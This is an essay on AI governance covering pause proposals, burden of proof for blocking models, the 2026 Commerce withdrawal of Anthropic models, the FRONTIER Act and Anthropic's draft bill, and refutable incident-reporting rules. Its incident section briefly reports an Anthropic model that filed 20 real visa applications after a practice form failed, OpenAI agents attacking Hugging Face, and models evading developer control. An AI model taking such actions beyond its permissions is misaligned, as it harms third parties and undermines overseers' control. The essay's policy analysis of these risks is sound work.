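In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit instead. Nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones until 60 to 90 days had passed. Officials could enforce this without defining superintelligence, though they would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

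Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept up the practice. These are median results from a very uncertain model. Lifland, whose group wants a pause followed by an international agreement, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The MIRI draft is one of the agreements Lifland would accept.

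Supporters of a global pause also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that a company should not stop if the others would keep racing. He says a careful company with a lead of a few months could instead spend that time on safety research with the most advanced models, just before its rivals catch up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) answers that a company could stop training frontier models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this kind of pause. The company would lose part of its lead, but it would also test the claim that competitors will never stop, which developers and their critics have so far mostly assumed.

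## Who must prove what: United States federal action in 2026

A ban on superintelligence would apply to systems that nobody has built. Governments also have to decide about finished models when tests have neither shown a danger nor ruled one out. The decision then depends on who has to prove what. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed rules for future cases like this.

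### Burden and standard

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had found no basis for doing so, then grounded the planes on 13 March because new evidence linked the two crashes. At first both regulators had much the same facts, but the FAA required evidence that the planes were unsafe before it would ground them, while China grounded them until they were shown to be safe.

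The two regulators placed the burden of proof on different sides. A rule also needs a standard of proof, which determines how much evidence counts as proof. A simple calculation links the standard to the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the loss from leaving a dangerous model in use, and D the loss from blocking a harmless one. By the same reasoning as for a law that rests on a doubtful premise, blocking has the lower expected loss when

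p > D / (D + H).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in most American civil cases. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That puts D at 10 and H at 1, so a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is ten times worse than blocking a harmless one would put D at 1 and H at 10, and should block a model when the chance of danger is above 1/11, or about 9%.

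The burden of proof matters so much under deep uncertainty because neither side may be able to prove its claim. Suppose either a government must show that p, the chance of danger, is above 9%, or a developer must show that it is 9% or less. If informed estimates run from 2% to 20%, neither can do so, and whoever has the burden loses. If everyone agreed on p, the decision would be the same whoever had the burden.

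### Proof of safety before release

Before a large airliner of a new design enters service, its maker must show the FAA that any failure likely to destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^−5 × 10^−5, or one in ten billion.

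AI developers can't do this calculation for a model. They have no failure rates for its parts, and two filters may not be independent, since one prompt could defeat both. Developers could instead write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

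*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments an AI developer might make for a model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would prevent one, the model would not cause one even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest, but developers can no longer use it once their tests fail to rule out a dangerous ability, as happened with the biological safeguards of 2025. They then have to rely mainly on their controls.

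A safety case sets out positive support for the claim that a system is safe, and critics can challenge each premise. Its weakness is that its author is looking for reasons why the system is safe. Boeing had to prove that the 737 MAX was safe, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Making developers prove safety therefore protects the public only if someone competent and independent examines the proof.

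### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

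On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and a legal power to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used a power it already had to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The models returned on 1 July.

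Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model. Export controls also put the burden on the company, which needs permission before it can go ahead. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so Commerce did not have to persuade a judge.

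The government gave little public explanation. PYMNTS, a business news site, gives the reason as "potential security concerns". A second article in Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and mentioned speculation about a link to an earlier dispute between the company and the Department of War. Rozenshtein mainly objected that no law set a standard for using the power. Without a standard, outsiders can't tell whether there was ever a danger to remove during those nineteen days.

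On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that events had confirmed its author's earlier warning that the voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance. Winter and Bullock had warned of roughly this when they urged governments to prepare.

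The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

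"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but an ordinary licensing system usually lets companies read the conditions for a licence and appeal against a refusal. The Trump administration's system apparently gives officials much of the control of a licensing agency without making them publish the rules.

### What happened when a court asked for the evidence

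The earlier dispute partly shows the difference a court can make. In February and March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued over these actions.

According to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down its model once the government had installed it on secure systems. The government's lawyer knew of no contrary evidence, and the court found that the government had not supported the technical premise of its designation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim".

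The case shows that officials sometimes make serious claims about an AI company with little evidence, and that requiring them to produce a record can expose this. The concerns about Fable 5 involved a different department and a different danger, so the case doesn't show that they were equally weak.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one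 incident. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The order takes effect immediately and lasts for up to 45 days. Unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, no court can intervene before a final order.
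3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
5. The developer can then go to a federal court in Washington, which can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

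The government formally has the burden of proof, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, decides whether the Secretary's own evidence is adequate. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting, where officials can use the same standard to suspend a company from new contracts, it means "information sufficient to support the reasonable belief" that something happened. That standard can be met with much less than a 50% chance of harm. The Secretary would also have to show only that a material risk exists, not that a disaster is likely.

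A separate part of the bill applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This requires an expected-value calculation, but there are no agreed figures to use in it. If a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk only when the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Two honest verifiers who estimated that chance at 2% and 20% would reach opposite conclusions.

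The bill fines developers that fail to hire a verifier or to respond to the verifier's report, but it does not forbid them to release a model that the verifier considers inadequately protected. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides what to do.

The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could leave out highly capable models trained with less computation. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

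### The Anthropic draft and the Senate

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but requires the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model.

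*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In terms of the formula, the judge would have to consider D but not H, which would raise the threshold, although a sensible judge might consider H anyway.

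Critics also complained that the draft would override some state AI laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell has proposed her own framework and wants the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. This could mean that officials do more testing or that developers need their approval, but only an approval requirement would put the burden of proof on developers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judges the framework mainly by whether it would replace the separate state laws with one national statute. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another bill. In September, Semafor considered it the only one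 with a chance of passing before 2027 and said it might appear within a week or so, but the senators were still negotiating in late October.

### One uncertain model under each rule

The table covers the rules whose terms are specific enough to compare. The first row is an AI version of aircraft certification, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Anthropic draft would create.

| Rule | Who must prove what | To whom | To what standard | If nobody can prove anything |
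|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer, that the model is safe enough | A regulator | A level of risk set in advance | The model stays off the market |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The developer, that officials should allow foreign users | Commerce | None published | Foreign users stay cut off |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | The Secretary, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody outside Commerce | A preliminary determination | The Secretary can block the model for up to 45 days |
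| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same | A hearing within Commerce, then a court | "Adequate evidence", then a limited review by the court | The order lapses |
| Anthropic draft | Commerce, that there is a foreseeable and imminent risk | A federal judge | The judge's own view, without deference | The model stays available |

Suppose a company has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. In a laboratory exercise with harmless materials, novices who use the model complete more steps than novices who don't. Informed estimates of the chance that the model would enable an attack with more than 50 victims range from 2% to 20%.

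If a regulator demanded proof that the chance of a mass-casualty attack was below 1%, the company could not release the model. Under export controls, the company would depend on officials whose standard it did not know. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block the model provisionally. The Secretary could probably keep it off the market afterwards too, because a 2% chance of such an attack is arguably a material risk and a court would overturn only an unreasonable order. If the Secretary did nothing, the company could release the model. Under the Anthropic draft, a judge would hear one expert say 2% and another say 20%, consider what users would lose, and probably leave the model available. The evidence is the same under each rule, so advocates of a rule need to defend the result it produces when the evidence is inconclusive.

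### Who has the evidence, and which mistakes can be undone?

Making developers prove safety gives them a reason to produce the evidence they hold. Those who would instead make the government prove danger can answer that it could do so if the law gave it access to that evidence. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of that access, because licensed verifiers would see unredacted records and the government could order extra assessments.

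The Anthropic draft is weaker here because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A government with such poor access would often fail to meet a demanding standard of proof even when the danger was real.

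Licensed verifiers would also compete for customers. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomes this and says the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so they would be accountable mainly to the licensing agency. The agency could revoke a verifier's licence after it approved a dangerous model, but the model might already have caused damage.

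People also disagree about which mistake is worse. Mowshowitz argues that errors with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, whereas a company can restore a blocked model. The June shutdown supports the second point, since Fable 5 came back after nineteen days. But customers lost a product they relied on, and Mowshowitz thinks the shutdown permanently damaged relations with American allies.

Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on how a model is released. An order issued after release can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it is reasonable to require developers of the most capable downloadable models to prove safety beforehand. The case for making the government prove danger is stronger when the developer can switch the model off, but it is still imperfect because the model could help someone build a weapon before then.

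Requiring proof of safety also becomes more restrictive over time. Developers have already found that capable models pass easy tests for dangerous abilities, so a regulator that insisted on proof that a model lacks these abilities might soon approve no new frontier models. The rule would then amount to a pause that the legislature never voted for. A regulator could avoid this by accepting a safety case based on filters and security, but would then have to judge how well those safeguards work.

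### Speed and abuse of power

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defends the use of a court by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He says a judge could act as quickly as judges do now when a workplace is dangerous, and agrees that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use the power. Mowshowitz replies that under workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, so the government can already block an activity before the two sides argue the case. He wants the same for AI, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

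A law could reconcile the two positions by letting Commerce block a model immediately but ending the order after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Fourteen days is the usual limit for a temporary order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side. Officials could act within hours, and a developer would not have to wait up to 45 days for an independent decision, as it might under the FRONTIER Act.

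The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any coercive power because an administration could block a model until it got political concessions. It prefers voluntary testing, which Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted since 2024. Officials can learn about a danger from voluntary tests, but the tests give them no power to stop a release if the developer disagrees. The events of June also suggest that a government without a clear legal power may stretch a different power or apply pressure in private, which is harder for courts and the public to check.

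Both bills try to block such alternatives. The FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official might avoid this clause by giving a different reason, such as the need to keep technology from foreigners. Politico reported that the Anthropic draft bars every other department and official from suspending a model, yet Cimino says the draft does not replace export controls. If he is right, officials would have a strong incentive to keep using export controls, which, unlike the new procedure, would not require them to persuade a judge.

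### Evidence that the government keeps secret

Governments have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help an attacker. They have weaker reasons to keep the rule itself secret, meaning what kind of danger justifies an order and who decides. A developer might train a model to pass a published test, but the government could publish the standard and keep the test questions private.

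The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind an order before the hearing, with no exception for classified material. The Secretary would therefore have to disclose any information from a secret source or not rely on it. Congress would receive every order within three days, but the public would see only final orders, with redactions. Users could lose access to a model for 45 days without any official explanation.

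Other areas of law have ways to let critics examine secret evidence. In American criminal trials, a judge can approve an unclassified summary for the defence. In some British national security cases, a lawyer with a security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected, but usually can't discuss it with them. Both are worse than open criticism but much better than none, because a finding of danger that only its authors have examined has barely been tested, even if it is correct.

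Some of the secrecy could also be temporary. When Commerce blocks a model, it could record what it expects the model to enable and publish that prediction once disclosure is safe. If the model later returned to use unchanged, perhaps after a successful appeal, outsiders could compare the prediction with what people did with the model.

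## Writing a proposal so that others can refute it

Anyone who proposes an AI rule can also record predictions for outsiders to check later. If advocates never say what would change their minds, their opponents won't know what evidence would persuade them, just as supporters of SB 1047 did not know what evidence would have satisfied Newsom.

### What a critic needs

A proposal is open to criticism if it contains six things:

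1. The conjectures it depends on, stated separately, so that a critic can attack one without having to deal with all of them at once.
2. The proposer's confidence in each, preferably as a number.
3. The rival options, including doing nothing.
4. Refuting conditions. A refuting condition is an observation, named in advance, that would lead the proposer to withdraw or change the proposal. It needs a date, because otherwise the proposer can always ask for more time.
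5. What will change if each condition occurs.
6. A date on which the rule expires or somebody has to review it.

Stating a confidence level for each claim shows critics where the proposal is weakest and lets people score the proposer afterwards. If a claim turns out to be false, an advocate who gave it a 99% chance deserves less trust next time, whereas giving it 60% was an ordinary mistake.

Stating what would refute a proposal can also create bad incentives. Suppose a legislature promises to repeal a reporting rule if the reports turn out to be useless. Developers who dislike the rule then have a reason to file useless reports. Promising an audit instead of a repeal would be safer.

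### Finding the hidden premises

Advocates often leave out the premises that most need criticism, usually because those premises seem too obvious to mention. *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* (Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn) recommends argument analysis for decisions in which probabilities are missing, and *Analysing practical argumentation* (Brun and Betz) explains how to do it. The analyst finds the conclusion, writes each stated premise as a complete sentence, and then asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

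An advocate might argue, "AI developers are the first to know when their systems go badly wrong, so the law should make them report serious incidents to a public body within 72 hours." The smallest addition that makes this argument valid is "if developers are the first to know, the law should make them report within 72 hours". But that only repeats the argument, so the analyst looks for a more general principle that the advocate would accept. At least one of the missing premises must be a value judgement, because facts alone do not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

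Brun and Betz offer several such principles. One of them, the "optimal choice principle", fits this argument and produces four premises:

1. A public body ought to learn of serious AI incidents in time to limit the harm.
2. A 72-hour reporting duty is likely to bring this about.
3. No alternative is likely to do so and is more suitable.
4. The side effects are negligible compared with the benefit.

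The advocate stated none of these premises. The first is a value judgement and the others are largely factual. An advocate could make the second premise easier to defend by replacing "likely" with "might", but the argument would then need the principle that governments should do whatever might achieve a good end, which is much harder to accept. Brun and Betz make the general point that a weaker factual premise requires a stronger and more questionable principle. Many arguments about AI risk combine a cautious claim about what could happen with an unstated principle that would justify almost anything.

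Analysts can also map which arguments count for or against each premise. This is more useful than a list of pros and cons, since one good objection can outweigh a dozen weak arguments in favour. For example, one objection is that companies will stop keeping records if they have to report what is in them. This counts against the second premise, but someone who accepts the objection can still think that a public body ought to know about serious incidents.

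Betz and Sebastian Cacean mapped the ethical debate about climate engineering for a German research ministry project. The map showed officials what each position committed them to. For instance, anyone who thought ambitious climate targets made some climate engineering unavoidable had to reject the religious objections to using it. Such a map can show that a position is inconsistent, but not which premises are true.

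### A 72-hour reporting rule

There are several alternatives to the rule in the example. A government could do nothing, as most do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, and 78 confirmed absences. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal duty to disclose in the United States. A government could also rely on voluntary databases, but these use different definitions and reporting methods, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). Or it could copy California, which usually allows 15 days to report an incident.

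New York has chosen 72 hours in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table divides the case for such a rule into five conjectures. The confidence figures and limits are invented, and the dates are set as if the rule started on the same day as New York's.

| Conjecture | Confidence | Refuting condition | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers notice serious incidents quickly | 60% | By January 2028, developers took more than 30 days to notice at least half of the incidents they reported | The law also requires monitoring and logs |
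| The legal definition covers the incidents that matter | 40% | By January 2028, a panel chosen in advance finds three serious incidents that the definition missed | The definition widens |
| Developers report what the law requires | 70% | By January 2029, developers have reported fewer than 80% of the reportable incidents that outsiders found | Independent audits begin |
| The public body uses the reports to reduce harm | 50% | By January 2029, no report has led to a warning, a repair or a new rule | Another body takes over, or the rule expires |
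| Reports made within 72 hours are accurate enough to use | 65% | By January 2028, more than half have needed a major correction | The deadline or the contents of the report change |

**Noticing.** There is some evidence against the first conjecture. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, which Anthropic disclosed in October. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

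A short deadline does not solve this problem. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that took three months to notice an incident and reported it the next day would have obeyed the law.

**Coverage.** There is already evidence against the second conjecture in California, where officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that future incidents may not be reportable. New York's law might well have the same gap as California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)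 notes that losing control of a model is reportable there only if it causes death or injury.

None of this is a reason to abolish incident reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Even a wider definition would miss some dangers if only developers had to report. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never hear of an attack that uses it. New York's reporting system will at least accept reports from the public, according to IRMI.

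A low number of reports could mean that there were few incidents or that developers were hiding them. To tell the difference, the public body needs a second source, such as security researchers or the companies that were attacked. Suppose outsiders find 20 reportable incidents, 12 of which developers had already reported. That suggests a reporting rate of 60%, which is below the 80% minimum. The true rate is probably lower still, because outsiders are more likely to find incidents that are hard to hide.

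Aviation may offer a way to raise the rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that NASA collects confidential safety reports for the FAA, the aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* relays the lesson that reporting should be separate from liability and that independent bodies should investigate. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. But broad protection would make it harder to hold a careless company responsible, as California is trying to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

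**Use.** Outsiders can check the fourth conjecture only if the public body tells them what it did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly by whether they have published records of specific incidents they received or handled. New York has exempted its reports from its public-records law, but it could still publish how many it received each year and how many led to action. Those counts would reveal very little to an attacker.

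**The deadline.** The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). Suppose the state has received 30 reports by January 2028. In 21 of them (70%), the developer got the cause badly wrong and later had to correct it, so the fifth conjecture has failed. But early notice has clearly been useful, because officials used five of the reports within days to warn other companies.

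The sensible response would be to divide the report in two. Within 72 hours, developers would say only what happened and whether it was still going on, and after 30 days they would explain the cause. New York is already close to this, because the first report needs only a date, a short description and a few other details. But according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer that learns more later *may* submit an amended report, so the legislature would have to make the second report compulsory. This change would repair the proposal, and not merely rescue it from refutation, if the legislature also made a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that fewer than a quarter of the 30-day explanations would need a major correction.

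### Prizes for changing a sponsor's mind

Two large funders of AI safety work have offered money to anyone who could show that they were wrong. One of them, the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million in September 2022. It published its own probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said how far an argument would have to change them to win a prize. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

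| Claim | The fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If developers build AGI by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Developers build AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Developers build AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

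The fund would judge the entries itself, without giving reasons or allowing appeals. As a check, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the entries and could secure smaller prizes for people the fund had wrongly passed over. The fund specified unusually precisely how far its opinion had to move, but not what would move it. When asked what could substantially change the fund's views, Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, answered, "We don't know." FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The contest therefore showed little about whether large prizes attract good criticism, but it did show that sponsors should secure the prize money before announcing a contest.

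Open Philanthropy (2023), since renamed Coefficient Giving, then ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. The judges were anonymous members of its staff. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and six winners. One winning essay argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views.

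In the discussion that followed, Schukraft said that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Perhaps the judges had been right, or perhaps they were reluctant to abandon beliefs that guided their employer's spending. Outsiders can't tell which, because Open Philanthropy published the judges' estimates from before the contest but not from after it. Mowshowitz complained that nobody knew which arguments the judges had found persuasive. He had earlier written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay but had not thought to enter it. A sponsor could fix much of this with little effort by publishing each judge's estimates from before and after the contest, with a sentence on what caused any change.

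### Consultations and simulations

Governments invite criticism through public consultations. In September 2025, for example, the European Commission asked for comments on draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI, a consultation listed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

A consultation can lead a government to change its position. In December 2024 the British government asked whether AI companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and said it preferred this option. It received more than 11,500 responses. Only 3% of those who used the online form supported the preferred option, while 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. Ministers have since stopped calling the opt-out their preferred option. But the responses mostly showed how strongly writers, artists and musicians opposed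 it, and did much less to test the government's claim that the change would help the economy.

The people who respond are not a random sample either. In a 2006 study of more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules but other comments did not. Businesses may have sent better evidence, but they can also afford to employ people to write comments.

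Some researchers are trying to find weak policies by simulation before anyone enacts them. Julia Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, started with short stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against that harm, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. For each combination it tried, a language model rewrote the stories as if those actions were in force, and a model trained to imitate the public's ratings scored how much less severe and widespread the harm now seemed. A search program then kept and recombined the best sets, scoring each by

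F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C the cost, D the public's support, and α, β and γ the weights that policymakers choose.

The program chose only a few cheap and popular actions when the researchers weighted the three equally, and many more when they gave priority to reducing harm. The method can therefore show how much a choice of policy depends on values. It can't refute a claim about a policy's effects, because M measures how much better a story sounds after a language model has rewritten it. Julia Barnett's group acknowledges this and recommends the results only as a starting point for discussion.

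### Why silence is weak evidence

Advocates sometimes point out that they invited criticism and nobody found a serious fault. As with the case for banning superintelligence, this means little if the critics had no real chance of finding one. Let f be the chance that a proposal has a serious fault, and d the chance that critics would find and publish it. If critics never report a fault that isn't there, the chance of a fault after they have said nothing is

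f(1 − d) / (1 − fd).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a proposal has a fault. If critics would report an existing fault 90% of the time, their silence reduces that chance to about 9%. If they would report it only 10% of the time, their silence reduces the chance only to about 47%, so inviting criticism has achieved almost nothing.

For AI rules, d is often low. Critics may not be able to see the evidence, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Some of that secrecy is justified, and the Future Fund refused to reward any analysis it thought would be harmful to publish. The people best placed to find a fault may be busy with other work, or may hope for a grant from the sponsor.

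Large numbers of objections can be equally uninformative if interested parties manufacture them, as tobacco companies did. In 2021 New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal US internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and one student who opposed it produced 7.7 million. Refuting conditions give some protection against this, because merely demanding more evidence does not meet them.

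Sponsors can raise d by paying critics and giving them access to confidential material. They should pay regardless of the verdict and let someone else choose the critics. Even then, critics who want to be hired again may hold back. Sponsors can also publish their replies, as the *AI 2027* team did when it answered titotal, so that readers can see which objections led to changes. But a sponsor can reply confidently to an objection it has not understood.

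Another remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A proposal's refuting conditions may likewise settle narrow claims about a rule while leaving the larger dispute about AI almost entirely unresolved.

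### Do tentative proposals lose?

Experiments only partly support the objection that admitting doubts is politically naive because legislators will follow an opponent who expresses none. In 11 studies with about 4,800 people, published in 2018, the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range. When people had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

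How an advocate expresses uncertainty also matters. In five experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, and less than a vague warning that the figure might be wrong. In a review published the same year, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that audiences react worst when they hear that experts disagree, which an honest description of AI risk has to tell them.

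Overconfidence can damage trust when later evidence contradicts a claim. In a 2022 British experiment, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed people an announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. After everyone read information that conflicted with the announcement, those who had seen the certain version lost more trust. Advocates of AI rules should expect new evidence to contradict their claims often, given how quickly the case for compute thresholds went out of date.

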